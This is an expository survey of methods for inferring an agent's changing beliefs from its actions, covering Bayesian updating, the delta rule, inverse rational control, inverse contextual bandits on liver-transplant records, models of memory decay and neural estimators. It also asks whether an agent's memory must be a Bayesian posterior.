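# Inferring an agent's changing beliefs from its actions, and whether its memory must be a Bayesian posterior

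## Beliefs, memory and actions: the problem and its basic concepts

An agent's beliefs are what it takes to be true or probable at a given time. An observer can rarely see them directly and usually has to infer them from the situation the agent faced, what it did and what happened next. Psychologists do this to estimate how quickly a volunteer learns which of two slot machines pays better. Neuroscientists do it to find brain activity that tracks an animal's expectations. Designers of AI assistants would like their programs to do it too, so that an assistant can distinguish a user who has forgotten where the phone is from one who is searching at random. The agent may be a person, an animal or an AI system, and the observer may be a human analyst or a program.

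An agent's beliefs are harder to infer from its actions when those beliefs change. Suppose a hospital accepts a donor liver of doubtful quality, the patient dies, and the hospital refuses the next liver of the same kind. The two decisions look inconsistent unless the observer allows that the first outcome changed the hospital's beliefs. The observer therefore has to infer both what the agent believed at each moment and the rule by which it updated its beliefs from experience.

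Chan, Curth and van der Schaar (2022), in *Inverse Online Learning*, studied this problem using records of real liver offers. Each record contains a context (the state of the organ and the patient, and whether others had already turned the organ down), an action (accept or refuse) and an outcome (how long the patient survived). Machine-learning researchers usually ask the forward question of how a program should learn from a stream of such cases. Chan and colleagues ask the inverse question of how an observer can work out the way an agent has learned from them, well or badly. They do not assume that the agent's beliefs are accurate, or even that they become more accurate with experience. In their model, the agent's choice depends on the effect it *perceives*, meaning how much better it expects the patient to do with the liver than without.

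*Inverse Contextual Bandits* (Hüyük, Jarrett and van der Schaar, 2022) treats liver allocation as a contextual bandit problem. At each step, the agent faces a new situation, picks one of several actions, and receives a reward that depends on both in a way it does not know beforehand. It learns nothing directly about the rewards of the actions it passed over, and its choice does not affect which situation comes next. This last condition roughly holds for livers, since the organs that arrive tomorrow depend little on who received one today.

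The record Hüyük and colleagues use contains less than Chan and colleagues' record. It has contexts and actions but no rewards, because Hüyük and colleagues regard the reward as the doctor's private valuation of the result. Even the fuller record rests on the assumption that the observer sees everything the agent saw and nothing else. This assumption fails if a surgeon notices at the bedside that a patient is frail and does not write it down. Chan and colleagues concede that nobody can generally verify it.

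### Bayes' rule and the posterior

To reconstruct a change of belief, the observer needs some idea of how beliefs change. The standard candidate is Bayes' rule. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* starts from the idea that belief comes in degrees, which ought to behave like probabilities. When evidence arrives, the agent drops every possibility that the evidence excludes to zero and scales up the rest by a common factor until they sum to one. Often the evidence excludes nothing and is merely likelier on some hypotheses than on others. The rule then takes its general form, for a hypothesis $h$ and evidence $e$:

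$$P(h\mid e)=\frac{P(e\mid h)\,P(h)}{P(e)}$$

Here $P(h)$ is the prior, the agent's degree of belief in $h$ before seeing the evidence. $P(e\mid h)$ is how probable the evidence would be if $h$ were true, according to the agent's model of how evidence arises. $P(e)$ is the probability of the evidence averaged over all hypotheses, and dividing by it makes the results sum to one. The left-hand side is the posterior, which serves as the prior for the next piece of evidence.

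Much work on inferring beliefs builds on a version of this rule that Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998), in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, set out for robots and other planners. Their setting is the partially observable Markov decision process. The world is in some state that the agent cannot see. The agent acts, the state changes with some randomness, and the agent receives an observation, an imperfect clue to the new state. Its belief $b$ assigns a probability $b(s)$ to every state $s$. After action $a$ and observation $o$, the new probability of a state $s'$ is

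$$b'(s')=\frac{O(s',a,o)\,\sum_{s}T(s,a,s')\,b(s)}{\Pr(o\mid a,b)}$$

$T(s,a,s')$ is the probability that action $a$ takes the world from $s$ to $s'$. Summing it over all old states, each weighted by the old belief, gives the agent's prediction of the new state before it makes an observation. $O(s',a,o)$ is the probability of observing $o$ if the action has led to $s'$, and multiplying by it corrects the prediction for what the agent observed. The denominator is the overall probability of that observation given the old belief and the action. It is the same for every $s'$, so dividing by it only rescales the new probabilities to sum to 1.

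Kaelbling and colleagues illustrate the update with a corridor of four squares, the third of which is the goal. The agent recognises the goal when it stands on it, but the other squares look alike. A move east succeeds with probability 0.9 and otherwise takes the agent west, and an agent that runs into the end of the corridor stays where it is. At the start, the agent gives each of the three ordinary squares a probability of one third. After moving east, it predicts probabilities of 0.067, 0.300, 0.333 and 0.300 for the four squares. It does not see the goal, so the third probability drops to zero, and rescaling the others gives 0.10, 0.45, 0 and 0.45. After another move east without seeing the goal, the belief is 0.100, 0.164, 0 and 0.736, so the agent now thinks it is probably at the eastern end.

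These four numbers replace the agent's entire past. They are a sufficient statistic, a summary that keeps everything relevant to a stated purpose. Kaelbling and colleagues explain that once the agent has computed its belief properly, more data about its past actions and observations would not tell it more about the current state or increase the reward it can expect.

The agent in the corridor is unsure where it is, but it has the right map. An agent can also be unsure about the map, and Hüyük and colleagues distinguish these two kinds of belief as state beliefs and environment beliefs. In *Inverse Rational Control*, Wu, Schrater and Pitkow (2018) simulated a foraging task that involves both. Food appears and disappears in two closed boxes, and coloured lights give an ambiguous hint of whether it is there. Whether the first box holds food now is a question about the state, and how often food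 appears in it is a question about the environment. Wu and colleagues gave their simulated agent the wrong rates. It assumed that food appears in the first box with probability 0.2 per time step and vanishes with probability 0.1, when the true figures were 0.15 and 0.05. The agent never revises these rates, so it has a misspecified model, a set of assumptions about how evidence arises that does not contain the truth. But it applies Bayes' rule to every hint, so its beliefs about the boxes are still posteriors, and an observer cannot conclude that an agent breaks Bayes' rule just because its beliefs are wrong.

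The transplant doctor, by contrast, can see the organ and the patient but must still learn the effect of the transplant. The two cases differ little mathematically because, as Hüyük and colleagues point out, the unknown workings of the world can be treated as a part of the hidden state that never changes, and the same kind of update then covers them. The difference matters more to an observer. Someone watching an agent in the corridor sees every action and observation that feeds its belief, but someone watching the doctors in Hüyük and colleagues' records never sees the private rewards they learn from.

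### Memory states and updating rules

Few agents can carry their whole past around with them. They carry a memory state, a summary of past experience on which they act, and an updating rule turns the old memory and the newest experience into the new memory:

$$m_{t+1}=f(m_t,x_t,a_t,y_t)$$

In this formula, $m_t$ is the memory at time $t$, $x_t$ the situation, $a_t$ the action and $y_t$ the outcome. If $f$ is Bayes' rule, the memory is a posterior, or a few numbers that determine one. But $f$ can be many other functions, some of which involve no probabilities.

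The best-known alternative is the delta rule, which psychologists also call the Rescorla-Wagner rule. Wilson and Collins (2019), in *Ten simple rules for the computational modeling of behavioral data*, use it as a basic model of how people learn the value of a slot machine. If $v_t$ is the current estimate of the value, then

$$v_{t+1}=v_t+\alpha\,(y_t-v_t)$$

The learning rate $\alpha$ lies between 0 and 1. Each outcome moves the estimate a fixed fraction of the way towards that outcome, so older outcomes count for less and less. *Influence of surprise on reinforcement learning in younger and older adults* describes the resulting estimate as a recency-weighted average of the rewards. The agent keeps one number per option, and that number doesn't measure how sure the agent is.

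AI systems have memory states too. *LAMB* (2026) describes an agent built on a language model in which a fixed-size summary replaces the growing transcript of past steps. A learned function computes each new summary from the old one, the last action and the latest observation. The summary holds several weighted hypotheses. According to *Belief Memory* (2026), existing memory systems for such agents store conclusions without recording how uncertain they are. If a user's remarks only hint at a preference, for example, the system stores the preference as a fact.

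*More Than Irrational* (Zhu, Katt and Kaski, 2025) models a mixed case, in which a person's recollections of past observations decay and change, and the person applies Bayes' rule to those that remain. The resulting belief is a posterior, but it is conditioned on the altered recollections rather than on what the person actually observed.

The phrase "sufficient statistic" can mislead here because it has two senses. Kaelbling and colleagues mean a summary that keeps all the information the past contains about the state of the world. Chan and colleagues use it in a weaker sense, to mean that the agent's memory determines what the agent *believes*, no matter how much of the evidence the agent has lost. Every agent that acts on a memory has one that is sufficient in the weaker sense, so this sufficiency does not imply that the memory is a posterior.

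### From belief to action, and back again

A belief by itself predicts no action. In the experiment behind *Human exploration strategically balances approaching and avoiding uncertainty*, participants drew cards from decks, and a Bayesian model computed from the cards each person had seen what that person should believe about the decks. The model could not predict which cards the person would explore next. For that an observer needs a choice rule, which turns beliefs into probabilities of action. When the agent can only accept or refuse, the usual form is the logistic rule:

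$$P(\text{accept})=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\kappa\,(v-c)}}$$

Here $v$ is how well the agent expects the option to turn out, $c$ is the threshold at which it is as likely to accept as to refuse, and $\kappa$ sets how sharply the choice depends on $v - c$. When $\kappa$ is zero the agent accepts with probability one half whatever the value of $v$, and when $\kappa$ is very large it accepts almost every option above the threshold and almost none below it. For a choice among several options, observers use the softmax rule, which gives option $k$ the probability $e^{\kappa v_k}/\sum_i e^{\kappa v_i}$. With two options, this rule reduces to a logistic function of the difference between their values.

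Both rules assume that, noise aside, the agent does what it thinks best. Chan and colleagues admit that their version leaves out agents who explore by trying an option that looks worse in order to learn about it. They think this is tolerable in medicine, where a doctor is unlikely to try a seemingly worse treatment out of curiosity, but it would be a poor assumption about someone playing slot machines.

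Because choice is noisy, any single action is compatible with many beliefs, so the observer infers a probability distribution over what the agent believed. Daunizeau, den Ouden and colleagues (2010), in *Observing the Observer (I)*, call this making inferences about inferences. The subject of an experiment has a posterior about the world, and the experimenter has a posterior about the subject, including the subject's posterior. The two can differ widely. For example, a monkey may be nearly certain that a box holds food while the experimenter has little idea how certain the monkey is. *Learning Dynamic Belief Graphs for Theory-of-mind Reasoning* (2026) writes the experimenter's posterior over the agent's belief as $p(b_t\mid o_t,a_t)$, the probability of a belief given what the agent observed and then did. An observer can compute this distribution by Bayes' rule without assuming that the agent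 uses Bayes' rule.

### Five outcomes and two agents

An example shows how much the updating rule can matter. An option succeeds four times and fails once. The failure comes last in one version of the example and first in the other. The first agent is a Bayesian who assumes that the chance of success is fixed and starts with a uniform prior, which makes every chance between 0 and 1 equally probable. After $s$ successes in $n$ trials, its estimate is the mean of its posterior, $(s+1)/(n+2)$. The second agent starts from 0.5 and uses the delta rule with a rate of 0.3.

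| Outcomes seen | Bayesian, failure last | Delta rule, failure last | Bayesian, failure first | Delta rule, failure first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 1 | 0.667 | 0.650 | 0.333 | 0.350 |
| 2 | 0.750 | 0.755 | 0.500 | 0.545 |
| 3 | 0.800 | 0.829 | 0.600 | 0.682 |
| 4 | 0.833 | 0.880 | 0.667 | 0.777 |
| 5 | 0.714 | 0.616 | 0.714 | 0.844 |

The Bayesian finishes at 5/7, about 0.71, in either order. The delta-rule agent finishes at about 0.62 or 0.84, depending on the order. Both agents move their estimates towards each new outcome, but by different amounts. The Bayesian moves less as it gathers evidence: a third of the way at the first outcome, a quarter at the second and a seventh at the fifth. To do so, it has to remember how many outcomes it has seen as well as its estimate. The delta-rule agent always moves three tenths of the way, so the last outcome has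 a weight of 0.3 in its final estimate and the first only 0.07.

If the chance of success is fixed, the order of the outcomes carries no information about it. The second agent then has a recency bias, meaning it gives recent outcomes more weight than Bayes' rule would under the task's true structure. The true structure matters because, if the chance drifted over time, a Bayesian who knew this would also favour recent outcomes. An agent has a negativity bias if it gives bad outcomes more weight than Bayes' rule would under the true structure. A delta-rule agent would have this bias in the same task if, for example, it took bigger steps after failures than after successes.

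Suppose both agents accept the option whenever their estimate exceeds 0.65. The Bayesian accepts after either sequence. The delta-rule agent accepts if the failure came first but refuses if it came last. An observer who mistook it for the Bayesian would have to explain the refusal some other way.

Noisy choices give weaker evidence. Under a logistic rule with the threshold at 0.65 and $\kappa$ at 20, the Bayesian refuses with probability 0.22 after a late failure, and the delta-rule agent refuses with probability 0.66. An observer who thought the two kinds of agent equally likely, and then saw one refusal, should favour the delta rule by about three to one. Those odds describe the observer's belief about the agent, and nothing in either agent's memory corresponds to them.

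Kaelbling and colleagues give a good reason to expect an agent's memory to be a posterior: an agent that knows how its world works and keeps a posterior needs nothing else from its past to act well. Chan and colleagues doubt that real agents keep one. They argue that exact Bayesian updating is intractable in all but the simplest cases, and people are known to simplify their past and overweight recent or very bad events. Both can be right, because a posterior may be enough for acting well without being the only memory that works, or the one that people, animals and machines have. Must the memory behind an agent's actions be a posterior? If it is something else, could an observer tell from the actions?

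## Observers that fix the updating rule in advance

Most methods for reconstructing an agent's beliefs assume a rule for how the agent updates them. The observer then estimates a few parameters, such as a prior or a rate of forgetting, by finding the values that make the recorded actions most probable. Fixing the rule reduces the amount of data needed, because these few parameters then describe how the agent's beliefs change over time, but an observer who assumes the wrong rule can badly misjudge the agent.

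### Inverse rational control

Wu and colleagues built their forager, a Bayesian agent with the wrong rates for its two food boxes, to test inverse rational control. This method infers which mistaken model of a task an agent has. It assumes that the agent knows the task's structure and is wrong only about its parameters. It also assumes that the agent plans well given the values it believes, so that, apart from some softmax noise, it chooses the actions with the highest expected long-run reward.

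The observer sees the coloured lights, the agent's movements, its button presses and any food it gets. The observer has to infer the rates at which the agent expects food to appear and vanish in each box, two parameters for how the agent thinks colour relates to food, and the agent's private rewards and penalties. In the simulation, food added 1 to the agent's reward and resting between the boxes added 0.2, while opening a box subtracted 0.3 and each step of travel subtracted 0.2.

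Wu and colleagues fit these numbers by expectation-maximisation, which alternates between two steps. In the first step, the observer works out how an agent with the currently guessed numbers would update and act, and computes a probability distribution over the agent's path of beliefs given the whole record. In the second, it adjusts the numbers to make the recorded actions and the inferred changes of belief more probable. Repeating these steps improves the fit until it reaches a peak, which may be only local.

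Wu and colleagues think an animal is unlikely to distinguish 70% confidence from 80%, so they divide each belief into coarse levels and let it drift at random between neighbouring ones. The observer therefore needs a distribution over paths, and the agent's actions help to locate its belief. If the agent's updating were perfectly precise, the observer, having seen every light, could work out the beliefs from the numbers alone. The observer also knows what the agent believes about a box immediately after the agent opens it, because the agent takes any food there and is then sure that the box is empty.

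From 5,000 time steps of behaviour, Wu and colleagues recovered parameter values close to the agent's own, and the inferred beliefs correlated strongly with the true ones. The fitted agent expected food to appear more often and vanish less often than the original agent did, which would make it open boxes more often, but a higher penalty for pressing the button partly offset this. When Wu and colleagues simulated a second agent with the fitted values, its choices, its time at each location and the gaps between its button presses closely resembled those of the first. An observer could hardly use these statistics to tell that the second agent was more optimistic about food and more reluctant to press.

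Wrong numbers can also give an exactly Bayesian agent a recency bias. Suppose the agent believes with probability $p$ that the first box holds food. One step later, before it sees a new light, Bayes' rule takes this belief to

$$p'=\gamma+(1-\gamma-\varepsilon)\,p$$

where $\gamma$ is the rate at which food appears and $\varepsilon$ the rate at which it vanishes. Any difference that an old light made to $p$ therefore shrinks by a factor of $1-\gamma-\varepsilon$ at each step. Under the true rates this factor is 0.8, and a third of the difference is left after five steps. Under the rates the agent assumes it is 0.7, and only a sixth is left. The agent therefore discounts old evidence too quickly for this task.

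The agent's wrong colour parameters similarly distort the weight it gives to different kinds of evidence. Wu and colleagues give the five colours a binomial distribution with parameter 0.4 in one state of the box and 0.6 in the other. If the colours stand for the five possible counts in four draws, the reddest and the bluest light should each change the odds of food by a factor of about 5. The agent assumes 0.42 and 0.66, so it changes the odds by a factor of about 6 for one of these colours and about 8.5 for the other.

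In the foraging task, the agent and the observer see the same lights. But when an animal judges its speed from the ground moving past it, its perception is affected by noise in its nervous system, which nobody else can record. *Inverse Rational Control with Partially Observable Continuous Nonlinear Dynamics* (Kwon, Schrater and colleagues, 2020) extends the method to this case, where the observer sees the true state of the world and the agent's actions, but not what the agent perceived.

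Kwon and colleagues use a task that neuroscientists give to animals in virtual reality. A target, the "firefly", blinks briefly on the ground, and the agent has to steer to that spot and stop. There are no landmarks, so the agent tracks its position by adding up estimates of its own movement, and it becomes less certain of that position as it goes. Its belief consists of an estimate of its position relative to the target and a measure of uncertainty. Kwon and colleagues update this belief with an extended Kalman filter, which approximates Bayes' rule by keeping the belief Gaussian.

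The fit has two stages. First, Kwon and colleagues train a pair of neural networks to perform the task well under any set of assumptions $\theta$ an agent might have about it, by giving the networks $\theta$ as an input and drawing a new $\theta$ for every training episode. The networks then stand in for a whole population of agents, each acting well by its own lights. Second, the observer samples sequences of perceptions that the agent might have had on its recorded path, computes the beliefs each sequence would have produced, and chooses

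$$\hat\theta=\arg\max_{\theta}\sum_{l=1}^{L}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\Big(\ln O(o_t^{(l)}\mid s_t;\theta)+\ln \pi(a_t\mid b_t^{(l)};\theta)\Big)$$

The index $l$ runs over the sampled sequences, and Kwon and colleagues use 50 of them. The first term measures how probable the imagined perceptions $o_t^{(l)}$ are given the true state $s_t$. The second measures how probable the recorded action $a_t$ is given the belief $b_t^{(l)}$ that those perceptions would have produced. After each improvement in $\theta$, the observer samples new perceptions and repeats the calculation.

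Kwon and colleagues tested this on 500 simulated fireflies, with 5 to 15 time points each, and the estimates closely matched the simulated agent's true parameters. More data made the peak of the likelihood smoother and moved it closer to the true values. But the agent came from the same family as the candidates, so the test shows only that the fit works when its assumptions hold, not whether any animal belongs to that family. *Rational thoughts in neural codes* (2020), a later study of the foraging task, adds brain activity to the behaviour and recovers both the agent's internal model and how its simulated neurons represent the task. Its agents are also simulated, so it has the same limitation.

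Researchers who study social reasoning in AI use the same approach and call it Bayesian inverse planning. In *Overcoming Multi-step Complexity in Multimodal Theory-of-Mind Reasoning* (2025), a language model estimates the probability of each action given a goal and a belief, and the observer selects the goal and belief with the highest accumulated likelihood. The language model replaces a hand-built choice rule, but the agent's belief still changes by a rule the observer has fixed.

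### Learning from rewards the observer never sees

Unlike the forager, doctors who allocate livers revise their model of the world as they go, and Hüyük and colleagues built inverse contextual bandits to follow that learning. In their model, an organ arrives and the agent chooses a patient for it. Numerical features describe each possible match, and the reward is a weighted sum of these features plus Gaussian noise with variance $\sigma^2$. The agent does not know the weights. Its belief about them is a Gaussian distribution with mean $\mu_t$ and covariance $\Sigma_t$. After choosing a match with features $x_t$ and receiving reward $r_t$, it updates by Bayes' rule:

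$$\Sigma_{t+1}=\Big(\Sigma_t^{-1}+\tfrac{1}{\sigma^2}x_tx_t^{\mathsf T}\Big)^{-1},\qquad \mu_{t+1}=\Sigma_{t+1}\Big(\Sigma_t^{-1}\mu_t+\tfrac{1}{\sigma^2}r_tx_t\Big)$$

The inverse of the covariance measures how much the agent knows, and every case adds to it. The update of the mean is easier to understand in an equivalent form:

$$\mu_{t+1}=\mu_t+\tfrac{1}{\sigma^2}\Sigma_{t+1}x_t\,(r_t-x_t^{\mathsf T}\mu_t)$$

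The bracket is the difference between the reward the agent got and the reward it expected, as in the delta rule, but the size of the step now depends on how uncertain the agent is. Suppose there is a single feature that always equals 1, the prior has mean 0 and variance 1, and the noise has variance 1. If the agent receives a reward of 2 twice, its mean moves halfway towards the first reward, from 0 to 1, and then a third of the way towards the second, from 1 to 1.33. Its variance falls to 0.5 after the first reward and to 0.33 after the second.

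The agent chooses by drawing one set of weights from its belief and applying the softmax rule to the rewards those weights predict. An agent with a wide posterior therefore chooses less consistently than one with a narrow posterior.

The observer can compute the covariance of this belief without knowing any rewards, because it depends only on the starting covariance and the features of the chosen matches, which are in the model or the record. The mean depends on the private rewards. The observer could compute the beliefs from the rewards, or the rewards from the beliefs, but it knows neither. It can infer them only because the model requires the rewards to come from one fixed set of true weights and the beliefs to make the recorded choices probable.

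Hüyük and colleagues use these ties to alternate between guesses. The observer starts by guessing the true weights and the agent's initial belief. It draws a set of missing rewards that would fit this guess and runs them through the update to get a belief at every step. It then draws the weights the agent might have acted on at each step, favouring those that make the recorded choice likely. These weights constrain the next draw of rewards. After many such draws (1,000 in the experiments, not counting the first 1,000, which are discarded), the observer adjusts its guess at the true weights and initial belief to fit the draws better. It repeats this procedure 100 times.

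A second version of the method drops the updating rule. It treats the agent's mean weights as a random walk with small Gaussian steps, which makes large jumps very improbable. The observer then looks for smooth paths that fit the agent's choices. This version requires no rewards, no prior belief and no linear formula for the reward. But it doesn't estimate the true weights, and it cannot explain why a belief changed. An observer might find that the agent became warier of older patients around a certain date, but could not attribute the change to a death the week before or predict how the agent would respond to the next death.

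Hüyük and colleagues compared the two versions on simulated agents that chose which of two real patients should receive each of 500 organs. They obtained the true weights by regressing survival time on eight features of organ and patient. The table gives the error in the inferred beliefs, measured as the sum of the absolute differences between the true and estimated mean weights, averaged over time and over five runs. The second column is for an observer who fits nothing and assumes that all eight features always matter equally. The third is for Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning, an older method that assumes the agent's weights never change.

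| Simulated agent | Equal weights | Unchanging weights | Bayesian updating | Smooth change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian, samples from its posterior | 0.395 | 0.206 | 0.140 | 0.178 |
| Bayesian, acts on its posterior mean | 0.385 | 0.248 | 0.120 | 0.149 |
| Switches to the true weights halfway | 0.238 | 0.262 | 0.234 | 0.150 |
| Moves steadily to the true weights | 0.238 | 0.165 | 0.153 | 0.134 |
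| Learns the true weights, then loses them | 0.238 | 0.154 | 0.147 | 0.140 |

The Bayesian version does best on the agents that are Bayesian, including one that doesn't choose the way the method assumes. On the agent that switches halfway, it does little better than fitting nothing. The smooth version handles the switch well, although it treats sudden changes as improbable. In the last row, the three fitted methods are too close to rank with confidence, given standard errors between 0.01 and 0.02. Hüyük and colleagues also tried fitting every time step separately, with no link between successive beliefs, and the error exceeded 1.1 for every kind of agent because a single choice contains too little information to locate a belief.

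They also measured how closely each method reproduced the agents' action probabilities. For the first agent in the table, the distance from the true probabilities was 0.025 for the method with unchanging weights and 0.024 for the Bayesian version, but the first method's error in beliefs was nearly 50% larger. An observer who checked only the predictions would have had little reason to prefer the Bayesian version, even though it was right about how the agent learned.

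Hüyük and colleagues applied the smooth version to American transplant records from 1995 to 2020. They took 2,500 organs and, for each one, the patient who received it and two others on the waiting list. They then traced how much each feature counted in the choice over time. Two blood measurements, creatinine and INR (which reflects how slowly blood clots), mattered least in 2000 and became much more important after that. They lost some importance towards the end of the decade and regained it from 2015.

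These movements fit the history of American allocation policy. In 2002 the authorities introduced the MELD score, which measures the severity of liver disease and gives the most weight to creatinine and INR. Doctors later increasingly used exceptions for patients whose need the score did not reflect, and in 2015 the authorities capped those exceptions. The method had no information about these changes. Bilirubin, the third blood measurement in the score, fits this history less well because it gained no importance until 2008. Hüyük and colleagues suggest that its smaller weight in the score may have hidden its relevance until patients became sicker.

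The liver results are good evidence that the method can detect changes in clinical practice, but weaker evidence about beliefs. A doctor who gives INR more weight after 2002 may have learned that it predicts survival or may simply be following the new score, and the records look the same either way. The analysis also provides no evidence that doctors update by Bayes' rule, because it used the version of the method without an updating rule. Hüyük and colleagues do not claim to identify anyone's real intentions, and they warn against running the method first and looking for historical explanations afterwards.

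### Bayes' rule applied to fading memories

An agent can also go wrong by forgetting, even if its model of the world is correct and its reasoning is exact. Zhu and colleagues model an agent that keeps an internal copy of everything it has observed and done. The copy decays at every step, at a rate set by a single parameter $\theta$, and the agent applies Bayes' rule to the altered copy.

The update from the corridor example, which combines the last belief with the newest observation, no longer works for such an agent. Suppose it sees a ball that tells it for certain to turn right, and two steps later the memory of the ball disappears. Its belief should return to an even chance of left or right. But the last belief gave "left" a probability of zero, and multiplying zero by the likelihood of a new observation leaves it at zero. The belief has already absorbed the lost observation, and one-step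 updating cannot take it out again. The agent has to discard the old belief and compute a new one from all the memories it still has:

$$\tilde b_t(s_t)\;\propto\;\sum_{s_0,\dots,s_{t-1}}p(s_0)\,O(\tilde o_t^{\,0}\mid s_0)\prod_{i=1}^{t}O(\tilde o_t^{\,i}\mid s_i)\,T(s_i\mid s_{i-1},\tilde a_t^{\,i-1})$$

Here $\tilde o_t^{\,i}$ is the agent's memory at time $t$ of its observation at time $i$, and $\tilde a_t^{\,i-1}$ is its memory of the action before that observation. The sum runs over every possible sequence of earlier world states. The memories have the subscript $t$ because the agent's memory of the same moment can change over time.

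The observer sees what the agent observed and did, but does not know its rate of forgetting or which memories have survived. The number of possible memory histories grows so fast that exact inference is infeasible. Zhu and colleagues instead use a nested particle filter, which represents a probability distribution by a set of weighted guesses. The outer layer consists of candidate values of $\theta$. Each candidate has an inner layer of simulated memories, which are guesses at what an agent with that rate of forgetting currently remembers.

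When the agent acts, the observer adds the agent's latest experience to every simulated memory and lets each memory decay at its candidate's rate. It then computes the belief each memory implies and the probability that an agent with that belief would have taken the recorded action. Within each candidate's set, the observer gives more weight to memories that made the action likely. It also gives more weight to a candidate if its memories together made the action likely. Over many steps, the observer learns how fast the agent forgets while tracking its changing belief.

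Zhu and colleagues tested the filter in a T-maze. The agent starts in a corridor, and a room at the bottom contains an object. The agent earns a reward for reaching the matching object in one of the two arms at the top, and the reward is larger if it arrives sooner. At each step, every stored sighting of the object has probability $\theta$ of disappearing from memory, so with $\theta=0.4$ a single sighting has about a 22% chance of surviving three steps. Zhu and colleagues trained a separate near-optimal policy for each of eleven values of $\theta$ from 0 to 1, so each policy accounts for the agent's forgetting. The agent with perfect memory steps down, looks once and goes to the correct arm. With $\theta=0.4$, an agent stays to look several times, and with $\theta=0.7$ it sometimes turns back to check again. With $\theta=1$, it guesses without looking.

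These differences in behaviour let the observer recover the rate quickly. Averaged over all eleven rates and five random seeds, the observer's estimate was within 0.009 of the true rate after 100 steps. The error had fallen by 90% after 45 steps and by 95% after 78. Most of the improvement came in the first 20 to 30 steps, or two to three runs through the maze. For an agent with a true rate of 0.4, the observer took a while to distinguish 0.4 from 0.6, because the two rates can lead to similar actions.

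The recovery depends on the observer already knowing the maze, the agent's goal, the exact form of the forgetting and the policy for each candidate rate. The true rate is also always among the candidates. The recovery further relies on the agents knowing how forgetful they are. A person who overestimates their memory would look once, walk on and guess at the junction, but none of the eleven trained agents behaves this way. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that their form of forgetting is probably too simple for realistic agents, and they tested no people.

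They do show a use for the estimate. They trained an AI assistant that could either remind a simulated user of what the user had seen, for a small penalty, or tell the user what to do, for a larger one. The assistant mostly left users alone when their forgetting rate was 0.3 or below. It gave more reminders and instructions to moderately forgetful users, and relied more on direct instructions at 0.9 and above, where a user would forget a reminder almost at once.

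### Networks trained on simulated agents

All these methods require calculating the probability of an agent's actions, which is impractical for many models of learning. Pan, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Variable Sequence Identification for Cognitive Models with Neural Network Estimators*, give the example of a game with three coloured arrows, each pointing left or right. The player has to learn which colour to follow and press the direction that arrow points. If two arrows point left and the player presses left, the observer cannot tell which one the player followed. The player's next update depends on which arrow it was, so the number of possible histories multiplies with every trial.

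Such a player is easy to simulate, however, and in a simulation the hidden variables are known. Pan and colleagues generate thousands of simulated players and train a neural network, LaseNet, to recover the hidden variables from the visible choices, stimuli and rewards. They then apply the trained network to records of real behaviour. The network processes each record forwards and backwards, so its estimate of what a player expected on trial 50 also draws on what the player did on later trials.

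The simulated agent can depart from exact Bayesian updating. Pan and colleagues include one agent whose Bayesian updates get noisier as the change in belief gets larger, and another that uses a delta rule with separate learning rates for good and bad outcomes. An observer who suspects either kind of updating can put it in the simulator without working out new statistics.

Pan and colleagues also applied LaseNet to recordings of mice. In one dataset, 48 mice chose between two options whose chances of reward changed over time, and the network's estimates of how much the mice expected from each option resembled those from a conventional fit of the same model. In another, 37 mice reported what they saw on a screen, and Pan and colleagues used the network to infer when each mouse was paying attention and when it was favouring one side. Summaries of behaviour based on these inferred states differed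 from those based on a conventional fit by an average of 0.027 for accuracy and 0.037 for the probability of choosing the right-hand side. Nobody knows what the mice expected or attended to, so the agreement is only between two ways of fitting the same model, and it could persist if the model were wrong.

A wrong simulator is a serious problem for this approach. When Pan and colleagues applied a model with four hidden states to an agent that had three, accuracy fell markedly. The basic network provides no measure of its own uncertainty, so its output doesn't show when an agent is unlike any in the training data. The network's recurrent memory is part of the observer's inference, not a learned model of how the agent remembers. The analyst who wrote the simulator decided how the agent updates.

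### Which biases the methods can represent

The methods differ in whether an agent that overweights recent or bad outcomes fits within their assumptions:

| Method | Recency bias | Negativity bias |
|---|---|---|
| Inverse rational control | Yes, if the agent thinks the world changes faster than it does | Yes, if the agent thinks bad news is more informative than it is |
| Inverse contextual bandits, Bayesian version | No, because the order of the cases does not affect the final belief | No, because good and bad surprises of equal size move the mean equally far |
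| Inverse contextual bandits, smooth version | Follows the resulting beliefs but does not connect them to outcomes | Follows the resulting beliefs but does not connect them to outcomes |
| Bayes' rule on decayed memories | Yes, because older observations have had longer to disappear | Only if the observer adds a kind of forgetting that spares bad memories |
| Networks trained on simulated agents | Only if the simulated agents have it | Only if the simulated agents have it |

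Inverse rational control assumes that the agent strictly follows Bayes' rule, but it can still allow for these biases by explaining them as mistakes about the world. Wu and colleagues point out that an animal may naturally assume that the chances of reward change over time when the experimenter has fixed them, and that their method can test for this if the candidate models include it. If an animal believed the chances were fixed but remembered old outcomes poorly, the method would have to fit it as an animal that believed they changed.

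Most of these models also keep the parameters of the updating process constant. The forager keeps its wrong rates for all 5,000 steps, and the agent in the maze forgets at the same rate throughout. A surgeon who overreacts to the first death and takes the second more calmly would fit neither model unless the observer had anticipated that pattern and added a parameter for it. Inverse online learning, which Chan and colleagues applied to the liver records, instead learns the form of the updating rule from the data.

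## A memory state learned from behaviour

In inverse online learning, the observer trains a neural network to compute each new memory from the old memory and the latest case. The observer thus learns from the data how much weight the agent gives to old and new outcomes, or to good and bad ones. Hüyük and colleagues had noted that a general function approximator could replace Bayes' rule in their model. Chan and colleagues use such an approximator, and their records also contain outcomes. The later paper *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Non-Stationary Learning Agents* (2024) again fixes the update rule in advance, by assuming that the agent learns by stochastic gradient descent.

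### Three assumptions about the agent

Chan and colleagues borrow the idea of potential outcomes from statistics. Each liver offer has two potential outcomes, how long the patient would survive with the organ and how long without it. The transplant centre learns only the outcome of the decision it makes. If it knew the expected value of both, it could accept whenever the treatment effect, expected survival with the organ minus expected survival without it, was positive. Chan and colleagues suppose that it instead acts on the effect it perceives.

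They make three assumptions about how such an agent behaves. *Mutual observability* means that the recorded context contains exactly what the agent knew when it acted. *Perceived optimality* means that the agent picks the action it expects to turn out better or, if its choices are noisy, becomes more likely to accept as the perceived effect rises. *Continual adaptation* means that the agent may change its policy at any time in response to experience. This last assumption rules out no agents, since one that never changes its policy also satisfies it.

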